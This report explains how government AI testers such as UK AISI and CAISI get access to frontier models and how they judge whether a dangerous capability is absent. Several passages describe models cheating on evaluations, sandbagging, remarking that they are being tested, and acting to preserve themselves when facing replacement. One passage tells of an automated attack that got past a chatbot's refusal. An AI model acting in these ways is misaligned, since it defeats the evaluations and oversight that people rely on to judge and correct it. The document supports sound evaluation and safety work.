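# Model versions and depth of access given to government AI testers

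## Who tests AI models for governments, and what they can be given

Several governments run teams that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, often before the public can use the models. A team might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or can break into a company's network on its own. The companies that build the models (the developers) can give testers very different kinds of access. One tester may get only the finished product through a chat window, while another gets a version of the same model that never refuses. If both ask how to make anthrax, the first gets a refusal and has to work out whether the model lacks the information or just won't provide it. The second gets the model's best attempt and can immediately check whether it would work.

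In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter described four government experts in London putting roughly that question to a chatbot, which refused to answer. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Persistence can get past a refusal, and how much persistence it takes is worth measuring in its own right. But this is an inefficient way to find out what a model knows, and if the attack had failed, the experts would have learned little about what it knew.

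### The testing bodies

Those four experts work for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department. The government announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It has £360 million in government funding and roughly 100 staff, who come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

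The British institute has no legal power to insist on any of this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on the developers' goodwill, which other governments can interfere with. For a time the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

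The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI too works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

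CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI. An Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The report also said the center had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Nearly all of the public record of its testing predates the change and uses the name CAISI.

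The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs in that it can legally demand access. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to test a general-purpose model to check the developer's compliance with the EU's AI Act or to investigate EU-wide risks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may request access to anything the developer's own employees can reach.

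These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, when the evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Office took its first formal step by sending developers requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a separate body, had begun testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The EU had to negotiate for that access, which came late (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

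For what these bodies actually look for, UK AISI has published the most detail. Its main areas are:

- **Cyber misuse.** Testers set a model to work on hacking puzzles or on simulated networks. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours.
- **Chemical and biological misuse.** Testers use question sets that a second AI model marks against experts' rubrics, long sessions in which specialists probe the model, and studies of whether people do better on a task with the model than with an internet search.
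- **Autonomy.** The question is whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions by itself, in ways that might limit human oversight.
- **Behaviour.** This includes whether a model recognises a test and acts differently because of it. The institute also studies how far chatbots can shift people's opinions.

UK AISI also tests safeguards, meaning all the measures a developer uses to stop misuse. CAISI focuses on national security, which in practice includes many of the same risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

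### How a released model is built up

A chatbot consists of separate components that users see as a single product, and a developer can withhold some of these components from a tester.

At the bottom is the model proper. A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. The computation runs on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and training consists of adjusting those numbers. Developers save copies as they go, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. The stack then goes up roughly like this:

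1. **Pretraining.** The developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Most of what the model knows about microbiology or computer networks comes from this stage, including things the developer would rather it didn't know.
2. **Post-training.** More training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and uses tools.
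3. **Refusal training.** This is really a part of post-training, but it matters enough here to count separately. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The training changes the weights, so there is no switch that turns it off afterwards. A developer who wants a version without it has to keep an earlier checkpoint or train another version. The underlying knowledge often survives refusal training, which is why the London testers could dig the recipe out.
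4. **Filters.** These are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that read the user's request or the model's answer and block it if it looks dangerous. They sit outside the weights, so the developer can disable them for one customer and leave them on for everyone else.
5. **Monitoring and account bans.** Software and staff look for misuse across many conversations, and the developer closes the accounts responsible. An ordinary customer who sent thousands of anthrax questions could expect to lose the account.

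Developers can give a tester almost any combination of model version and safeguards. They may turn the filters off but leave the refusal training in, so the model can still refuse requests. Or they may provide a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, with the filters off as well. A developer that monitors testers by logging their queries can read the test questions, so UK AISI has asked for guarantees that developers won't log its work.

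In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post written before its 2025 change of name, the AI Security Institute asked for a helpful-only version of the model as well as the version due for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further. Testers can use the helpful-only version to estimate how much harm the model could do without safeguards, and the release version to see how much of that harm a member of the public could cause with it. If they have only one version, they have to guess the other result.

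### Black box, grey box, white box

Testers vary in how deeply they can access a model, as well as in which model they get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort depth of access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Their names for the levels are common in the field.

With **black-box access**, the tester can send queries to a model and read its outputs but doesn't receive the model itself. Testers usually do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software talk to a model running on the developer's servers. For example, a tester might send the model 200 hacking puzzles and count how many it solves.

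With **grey-box access**, the tester also gets limited access to the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. On a multiple-choice question about handling a pathogen, for example, a grey-box tester can look up the probability the model assigned to the right answer. This gives a steadier estimate from far fewer queries than asking the question many times and counting the right answers, as a black-box tester would have to do. Charnock and colleagues also classify fine-tuning as grey-box access. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on examples the tester chooses.

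With **white-box access**, the tester can see and change everything. For example, a tester could record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question, and alter them partway through to see whether a capability appears that ordinary questioning never revealed. Anyone who has a model's weights and the hardware to run them can do this, including with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. The AI Security Institute has tested the cyber capabilities of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The developer of a closed model can give white-box access without handing over the weights, either by letting testers work on its premises or by building an API that exposes the model's internals.

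The borders between the levels are somewhat unclear. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, but as white-box access if the tester can also rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines what the model is trained to do. Elsewhere in the same paper, they list fine-tuning under white-box access without qualification. An agreement that promises a tester "grey-box access" would therefore need to specify what that includes.

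These levels do not indicate which version of the model the tester has. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models as *black-box* access, along with intermediate checkpoints, the ability to disable filters, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. This is consistent, since a tester can use all of those by sending queries and reading replies. But "black-box" then covers both testers from the anthrax example, the one who is refused and the one who gets an answer. For judging what a model knows about weapons, black-box access to a model that never refuses is probably more useful than log-probabilities from a model that refuses every relevant question. Readers therefore need to know both the version and the depth of access to tell what the tester could have found.

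Charnock and colleagues add two dimensions: time, meaning how long the testers have, and information. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Short testing periods make deeper access less useful, because a team allowed to fine-tune a model may not be able to finish a useful training run in four days.

Information covers what the developer tells testers about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and the model's safeguards. Even small disclosures can matter a good deal. For example, testers who can read the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, can see whether a refusal might come from an instruction rather than a lack of ability. The Star reported that UK AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading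 models are trained. They therefore cannot check, for instance, whether a developer removed virology papers from the training text.

### What is public about the access testers get

NIST's short announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the most direct official account of American practice. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST said developers "frequently" provide models with "reduced or removed safeguards" to allow thorough testing of capabilities that bear on national security. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

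The NIST announcement shows that testing on something other than the finished product is ordinary practice in the United States, but it is otherwise vague. The figure of 40 appears to include tests both before and after release, so it is not a count of pre-release tests. "Frequently" could mean most of the time or a third of the time. "Reduced or removed safeguards" could equally describe a model with its filters off but its refusal training intact or a helpful-only model, and a tester could learn far more about bioweapons from the second. NIST did not name the models or mention fine-tuning, reasoning text or weights.

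CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports on models, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). UK AISI publishes more than CAISI but shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

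Most of what outsiders know about particular tests therefore comes from system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe the models and the tests behind their release, and from test reports that government bodies or private evaluators publish under their own names. Both are incomplete. Developers decide what goes in the system cards, and they often summarize weeks of work in a sentence such as "UK AISI tested the model before release". A card's mention of a kind of access is fairly good evidence that the testers had it, but an omission is only weak evidence that they didn't.

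## Finding a capability and ruling one out

If a model breaks into a test network once, it can break into that network, no matter how many earlier attempts failed or how clumsy the testers' set-up was. If it fails every time, the testers know only that it failed under their conditions. They need several more assumptions to conclude that it can't break in.

A success doesn't demonstrate a capability, though, if the model cheated, for example by finding a file that contains the answer. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Discounting the cheating can change a result a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case involving METR, a private testing organisation that measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a set success rate.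 The estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded the runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

To argue that a model lacks a capability, testers need four premises:

1. The tests found no success.
2. The model was trying. It did not refuse, and it did not fail on purpose.
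3. The testers' methods reach what a misuser or later user could reach with prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.
4. The tested version is no weaker than the one that matters, which is usually the one the public will get.

If all four premises hold, the model probably lacks the capability or shows it too rarely to matter. Otherwise, the failures may have another cause. The London testers who got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot didn't need any of these premises to show that it could produce one. Deeper access is most useful to testers who want to rule a capability out.

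### Premise 1: the tests found no success

Suppose each attempt at a hacking puzzle succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, one attempt will usually fail, but ten attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time. A tester who tries once will therefore probably miss a capability that a misuser would probably find in ten tries.

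The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate, p, after a run of failures. If ten attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.26, so the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. For large n, the bound after n straight failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300.

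This result is weak if the concern is someone who keeps trying. If the true success rate is 26%, a person who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that ten attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, testers need to show that the true rate is below about 0.5%, which takes nearly 600 failures in a row.

The attempts also have to be at the same task. If a model fails once at each of a hundred different puzzles, that puts an upper bound on its average success rate, but one of those puzzles could still be fairly easy for it.

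Pass@k can also exaggerate the danger, since someone misusing the model has to recognise which attempt worked. A hacker can see at once whether an attack got in, but someone with ten different recipes for a pathogen may have no easy way to tell which is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting models submit repeated answers raised their scores by 25 percentage points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without that feedback.

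Partial credit makes failures more informative. UK AISI scores its simulated attack on a corporate network by how many of the 32 steps a model completes. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. The best single run in that study reached step 22. None of these runs finished the attack, but a model that stalls at the second step is much further from being dangerous than one that reaches the 22nd.

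The most helpful kind of access for premise 1 is a large enough query allowance. Charnock and colleagues note that the rate limits on commercial products can stop testers from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result. Access to log-probabilities reduces the number of queries they need. Testers can also run fewer trials by using UK AISI's method in *Knowing When to Stop*, which stops repeating trials once an estimate is precise enough. It cut 57% to 97% of planned trials across nine validation settings without changing the overall conclusions. The method is more cautious about stopping with weak models, where a rare success matters most.

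### Premise 2: the model was trying

Suppose a model fails all 50 questions about growing a pathogen. If it refused to answer, the testers are in the same position as with the anthrax question. If it answered incorrectly, it may not know the right answers, or it may be deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging.

Testers who use a helpful-only model mostly avoid refusals. The raw chain of thought can show whether a model worked out the right answer and then gave a different one. Fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an ability that the model was holding back.

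Testers also rely on what the developer tells them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, OpenAI told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed both statements were true without verifying them.

### Premise 3: the testers' methods reach far enough

Suppose testers use a chat window to ask a model to attack a network, and the model fails. A criminal could give the same model hacking tools and software that feeds it the results of each command, then leave it running for a week. The failed test is only weak evidence that the model would fail under those conditions too.

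How thoroughly testers need to probe a model depends on whom they are worried about. A few sensible prompts may be enough to show what a novice could get from it. A hostile state could fine-tune the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities, which testers can't copy. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out the capabilities that a well-motivated actor could.

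For premise 3, testers need fine-tuning access, the developer's best prompts and tools, and permission to run the model for a long time. The need for long runs is easy to overlook. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, uses tokens at every step, and testers usually cap the total to control costs. They count a run that reaches the cap as a failure, even if the model was one step from finishing.

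UK AISI studied these caps in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). The institute and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private hacking tasks on older and newer models, the newest from November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI also used compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a run with a summary so that the model can keep working past its normal memory limit.

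For about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The study covered only cyber tasks, and its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

UK AISI's long runs cost about $10 each on average, and none reached $60, but repeating them gets expensive. At $10 a run, the 300 failures needed to get a bound of 1% on the success rate would cost about $3,000 for one task, or over $200,000 for all 71 puzzles in UK AISI's narrow hacking suite.

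AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, varied the token budget across several fields and compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person needs. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the 20-hour network attack on a budget below 30 million tokens.

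Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking puzzles, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. It also made progress in the field look faster, because the trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

McFadyen and colleagues give the technical details. They tested six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and reused UK AISI's data from two cyber tests, for 12 models in all. Each model got five runs per task. That is enough to show an average trend over many tasks, but five failures on a single task still allow a true success rate of 45%. They found these average gains from going beyond the budgets that evaluators typically use:

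| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

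UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but it measured from 1 million tokens, well below the most generous budgets already in use, which is why the figure looks inconsistent with this table. HealthBench is the real exception, since every model levelled off within the usual budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit.

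A score that is still rising at the token cap is only a lower bound on the model's ability, a view OpenAI shares in its playbook. McFadyen and colleagues tested for levelling off by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. They called a curve flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a failure there can't support premise 3 for anyone who can afford more tokens. UK AISI found gains of up to 59% on its simulated networks when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

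A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance levelled off on the 32-step attack, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even this result applies only to their set-up, and that different tools or a different way of dividing the budget might improve a model's performance.

### Premise 4: the tested version is no weaker

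UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks, which no model, including the earlier checkpoint, had done before. Anyone who had relied on the earlier checkpoint to conclude that Mythos Preview lacked this capability would have been wrong.

To support premise 4, testers need the final checkpoint, or good evidence that the one they have is at least as capable. A stronger version is fine for ruling a capability out, because if it fails, the final version should fail too. Developers can make a model more capable after release by adding web search or other tools, so a result can go out of date even when the weights stay the same.

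### Writing the argument down: the inability safety case

Other industries have a standard way to make this kind of argument, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) adapted the format to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They came from UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their template is for arguing "inability", meaning that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. AISI says in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

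A tester who followed the template would work through these steps:

1. **Choose the threats.** Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The tester starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
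2. **Choose tasks to stand in for the attack.** The template uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The tester needs expert opinion or experiments to show that failure on the puzzles predicts failure in a real attack.
3. **Set a threshold.** The tester finds out how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do with only an internet search. The model must not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level.
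4. **Run the tests.** The model can work alone or with some human oversight, or the tester can study people who use it.
5. **Show that the tests did not underestimate the model.** The template names two ways this could happen: the testers didn't work hard enough to draw out the capability, or the model was sandbagging.

Step 4 supplies premise 1, or a slightly weaker version of it, since it allows the model to solve some puzzles as long as it stays below the threshold. Step 5 covers premise 3 and the sandbagging half of premise 2. The argument assumes there are no safeguards, so refusals should not be an issue, but the tester then needs a version of the model without safeguards. The template has no separate claim for premise 4, and the closest it comes is a commitment to revise the case if monitoring after release reveals new risks.

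Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways the argument could fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on. Another is that a state may have better training data than the testers. To address the second, they suggest a conservative threshold, so that a model could do somewhat better in the real world than in the tests and still not be dangerous.

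The paper gives no support for its important assumption that the two problems in step 5 are the only ways to underestimate a model. Its description of the best available elicitation covers prompts, tools, supporting software and fine-tuning, but not a large token budget. Less than two years later, UK AISI found that a large token budget could change a time horizon by a factor of seven.

### Can anyone show that a capability is absent?

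Logically, no amount of testing can rule out a capability, because somebody may find a better prompt later and testers can't try every tool that a future user might build. In its 2024 post, the AI Security Institute said the science was too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

But a government can decide how to respond to a new model without proof. It needs an upper bound on what the model can do, an estimate of the capability level that would be dangerous, and a gap between the two that is larger than the likely errors.

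METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or survive on their own while evading shutdown. It estimated the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then checked for ways the estimate could be too low:

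- Counting the runs in which the model cheated as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.
- Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

METR then projected six months of fast progress, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It used 20 hours as a rough upper bound and judged that even a model at that level would probably pose neither danger. It said it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

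The projection seems to have held. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored about 6 hours, or about 13 hours with the cheating runs included. The second figure is close to the worst case, but the comparison is rough because METR has since updated its task suite.

Ruling out a capability requires a large margin. If too small a token budget had caused a sevenfold error in METR's estimate, like the one UK AISI found on hacking puzzles, the true time horizon would have been about 19 hours, and almost none of the margin would have been left for further progress. METR could discount this possibility because it had tested large budgets. It also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

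As models improve, their test results get closer to the danger threshold. UK AISI says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as this happens, because small doubts about the tasks, the threshold or sandbagging start to matter. Past that point, developers have to argue that their safeguards will prevent misuse. UK AISI expects that even those arguments will usually need some claim about inability, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

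## Which version is tested, and for how long

Developers keep changing a model until the day they release it, and often afterwards. A government team with early access therefore usually tests something a little different from the product the public will use, and has to work out which of its results still apply. Four versions are worth telling apart:

- **An early checkpoint** comes from partway through training and may lack skills that come late in training, such as using tools or refusing requests.
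- **A launch candidate** is a checkpoint that the developer expects to release, perhaps after small changes.
- **The production model at release** is the finished model with its filters and monitoring in place.
- **The updated product** has the same name weeks or months later, but the developer may have changed the model, its filters or its tools.

### When a result carries over

If an early checkpoint can break into a test network, the released model very likely can too, because later training rarely removes a skill by accident. The developer might remove the skill on purpose, or use refusals and filters to stop the public from using it. If the checkpoint fails, testers can conclude much less, because more training may be enough for the model to succeed, as it was with Mythos Preview.

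Failures found in a launch candidate can be assumed to apply to the released model if someone shows that nothing relevant changed before release. The obvious way to show this is to rerun some of the same tests on the final version and compare the results. Anthropic made this comparison itself for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports no significant differences between the released model and the snapshots (Anthropic's word for checkpoints) that UK AISI and Apollo Research had received. The comparison covered only the dimensions that Anthropic or the testers had studied.

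The labels in system cards are little help in judging how close a checkpoint was to the final model. Anthropic's introduction to the outside tests calls the copies "late pre-deployment snapshots", but UK AISI's summary on the next page calls its copy "an early snapshot". The delivery date is more useful. UK AISI received its copy one week before release.

Findings about a model's behaviour probably carry over to the released version less well than findings about its abilities, because developers adjust behaviour late in training. UK AISI found that the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot remarked, without prompting, that it was in a test in 16.6% of cases, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. A little more training could have moved that figure in either direction. The same caution applies to the results of *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which compared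 a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 with three released models to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

A developer can also sell one model as two products. In 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 could carry out any attack that Mythos 5 can if someone got past its safeguards. But testers can't infer much about Mythos 5 from Fable 5's failure to carry out an attack, because the safeguards may be the only reason it failed.

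Test results can go out of date after a model's release, even if no new model is announced. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its scores for older models might come from later versions than the ones it had launched. Two system cards can therefore give different scores for the same model without either being wrong.

OpenAI also kept revising the Astra card after releasing the model on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month it had corrected a misconfigured medical test, updated some alignment tests, and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. If testers had concluded in August that Astra couldn't complete some long attack, they would need to check again using a dot.

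### The joint test of o1

The best-documented early case is OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The British institute and its American counterpart, then called US AISI, tested it together and shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the model's release on 5 December 2024. They published a full report about two weeks later.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that each institute ran its own tests, following the same routine. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks and checked the results for problems that might be holding it back. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, then ran all the tests. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more fixes, and ran all the tests again.

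They compared o1 with four models that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were the main scores:

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles, ten attempts each | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking puzzles for a technical non-expert, ten attempts each | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking puzzles for a cybersecurity apprentice, ten attempts each | UK | 36% | 46% |
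| Improving a machine learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The report's summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but its results section and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%. That level had only 13 puzzles, so the difference is about one puzzle.

US AISI found that o1 did worse than human experts on four sets of biology research questions and about as well on a fifth, which involved reading tables. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

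The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, except in cryptography, where it solved three puzzles that none of the others could. It solved one of these in all ten attempts and another only once. If the conclusion is right, it is reassuring, because a model that can do no more than existing ones adds little new danger. But the test had three weaknesses, which affect the conclusion in different ways.

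**OpenAI had not added all the mitigations.** This mostly helps in measuring capabilities, since a model with fewer safeguards should refuse less often. But the institutes did not say which mitigations were missing, so readers can't tell how much refusals might still have lowered the scores. The test also couldn't show how well the released model would resist misuse.

**The model had trouble calling tools.** An agent that knows the right command but writes it in the wrong format cannot run it. The testers adapted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

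These faults weaken the comparison as well as the individual scores. Public models would be less likely to have them, so o1 may have looked weaker by comparison than it was. Its 50% on software engineering, against 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could reflect poorer engineering or just badly formatted commands. This objection doesn't apply to the three cryptography puzzles o1 solved, because a fault in calling tools can't help a model solve a puzzle.

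**The testers had limited time.** UK AISI said that, because of this and the test's other limitations, it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities" for o1. It had tried only one type of agent and hadn't tuned it to individual tasks. US AISI stopped each attempt at its hacking puzzles after 100 messages, and o1 was still solving new ones at message counts where the other models had mostly levelled off. The 45% is therefore better read as a lower bound.

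Even ten attempts per puzzle left some doubt about how the models compared. On one non-expert puzzle, o1 failed all ten times, while both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each succeeded once. If o1's true success rate had also been 10%, it would still have had about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

The tool faults and the limited time both lowered o1's scores, so the report is good evidence of what o1 could do but weak evidence of its limits. Consistent with this, the institutes warned against taking the results as a sign that o1 was safe or appropriate to release. They also said they were making no claims about other versions of the model, which, strictly speaking, include the one people used.

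Having two testers also helped. On the American puzzles o1 came first, and on the British ones it came behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both gaps were small enough to be chance, but a government that saw only one set of results might have misjudged how o1 compared with its rivals.

### What testers can do in a week

The institutes did not say how long they had with o1. UK AISI got its snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. That left at most five working days, including the time to write a summary for the system card. Anthropic acknowledged that it had asked for the findings on "fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers also had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.

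Comparable figures for 2026 models are scarce. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a government spokesperson said UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week". This confirms that the test took place, but not how long the institute had the model.

A week is enough to run tests that already exist. Testers can run automated hacking puzzles in parallel, so with a large enough query allowance they could make thousands of attempts in a few days. They can also try standard ways of getting past refusals. According to Charnock and colleagues, short periods let testers find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of a model's capabilities. They say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't:

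- design new tests or adapt old ones;
- build agent software to suit the model;
- rerun tests that went wrong.

Much of this work has to happen in order, so extra computing power doesn't solve the problem. With o1, the testers had to run the model, read what it did, fix their set-up and run it again. More computers would have shortened the runs but not the reading. Extra staff would have helped with the reading, but the second full run would still have had to wait for the fixes.

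A week is also too short for most studies with human participants. US AISI suggested that laboratory studies, in which people attempt practical biology with a model's help, would give a better idea of real-world risk than its multiple-choice questions. Testers would have to recruit participants and give them time to do the experiments.

Testers also need time to follow up surprising results. When UK AISI put the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot in situations where the model was going to be replaced, it acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. The snapshot also mentioned being in a test far more often than those models, so it may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested, not because it was less inclined to preserve itself. To find out which, testers would need scenarios that the model finds more realistic. UK AISI took some first steps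 to check its results and said it was still working on the realism of its tests.

A week of testing is therefore a poor basis for ruling out a capability, except perhaps when the model falls far short on tests the team has already refined.

One solution is to give testers access that doesn't depend on a launch date. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, in what OpenAI described as an ongoing collaboration. CyberScoop reported that the part covering GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent ran until August. According to the same article, Anthropic said it gave American and British government researchers access to Claude at different stages of development. Testers who already know a developer's systems can spend less of a short final test learning how to use them.

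### When the model changes during the test

Longer access gives a model more time to change before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice sets for most tests, and may end up too different from the version the testers received. A team that starts four weeks before release gets a less finished model than one that starts a week before. In between, the developer might fix defects such as o1's trouble with calling tools.

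Of the four premises for ruling out a capability, extra testing time strengthens the third, that the testers' methods are good enough to find it. But extra time can weaken the fourth, that the tested version is at least as capable as the released one.

A developer could freeze the model while the testers work, but that may delay the launch. It could instead send each new checkpoint when it is ready, but testers would then have to repeat tests, losing some of the time they had gained.

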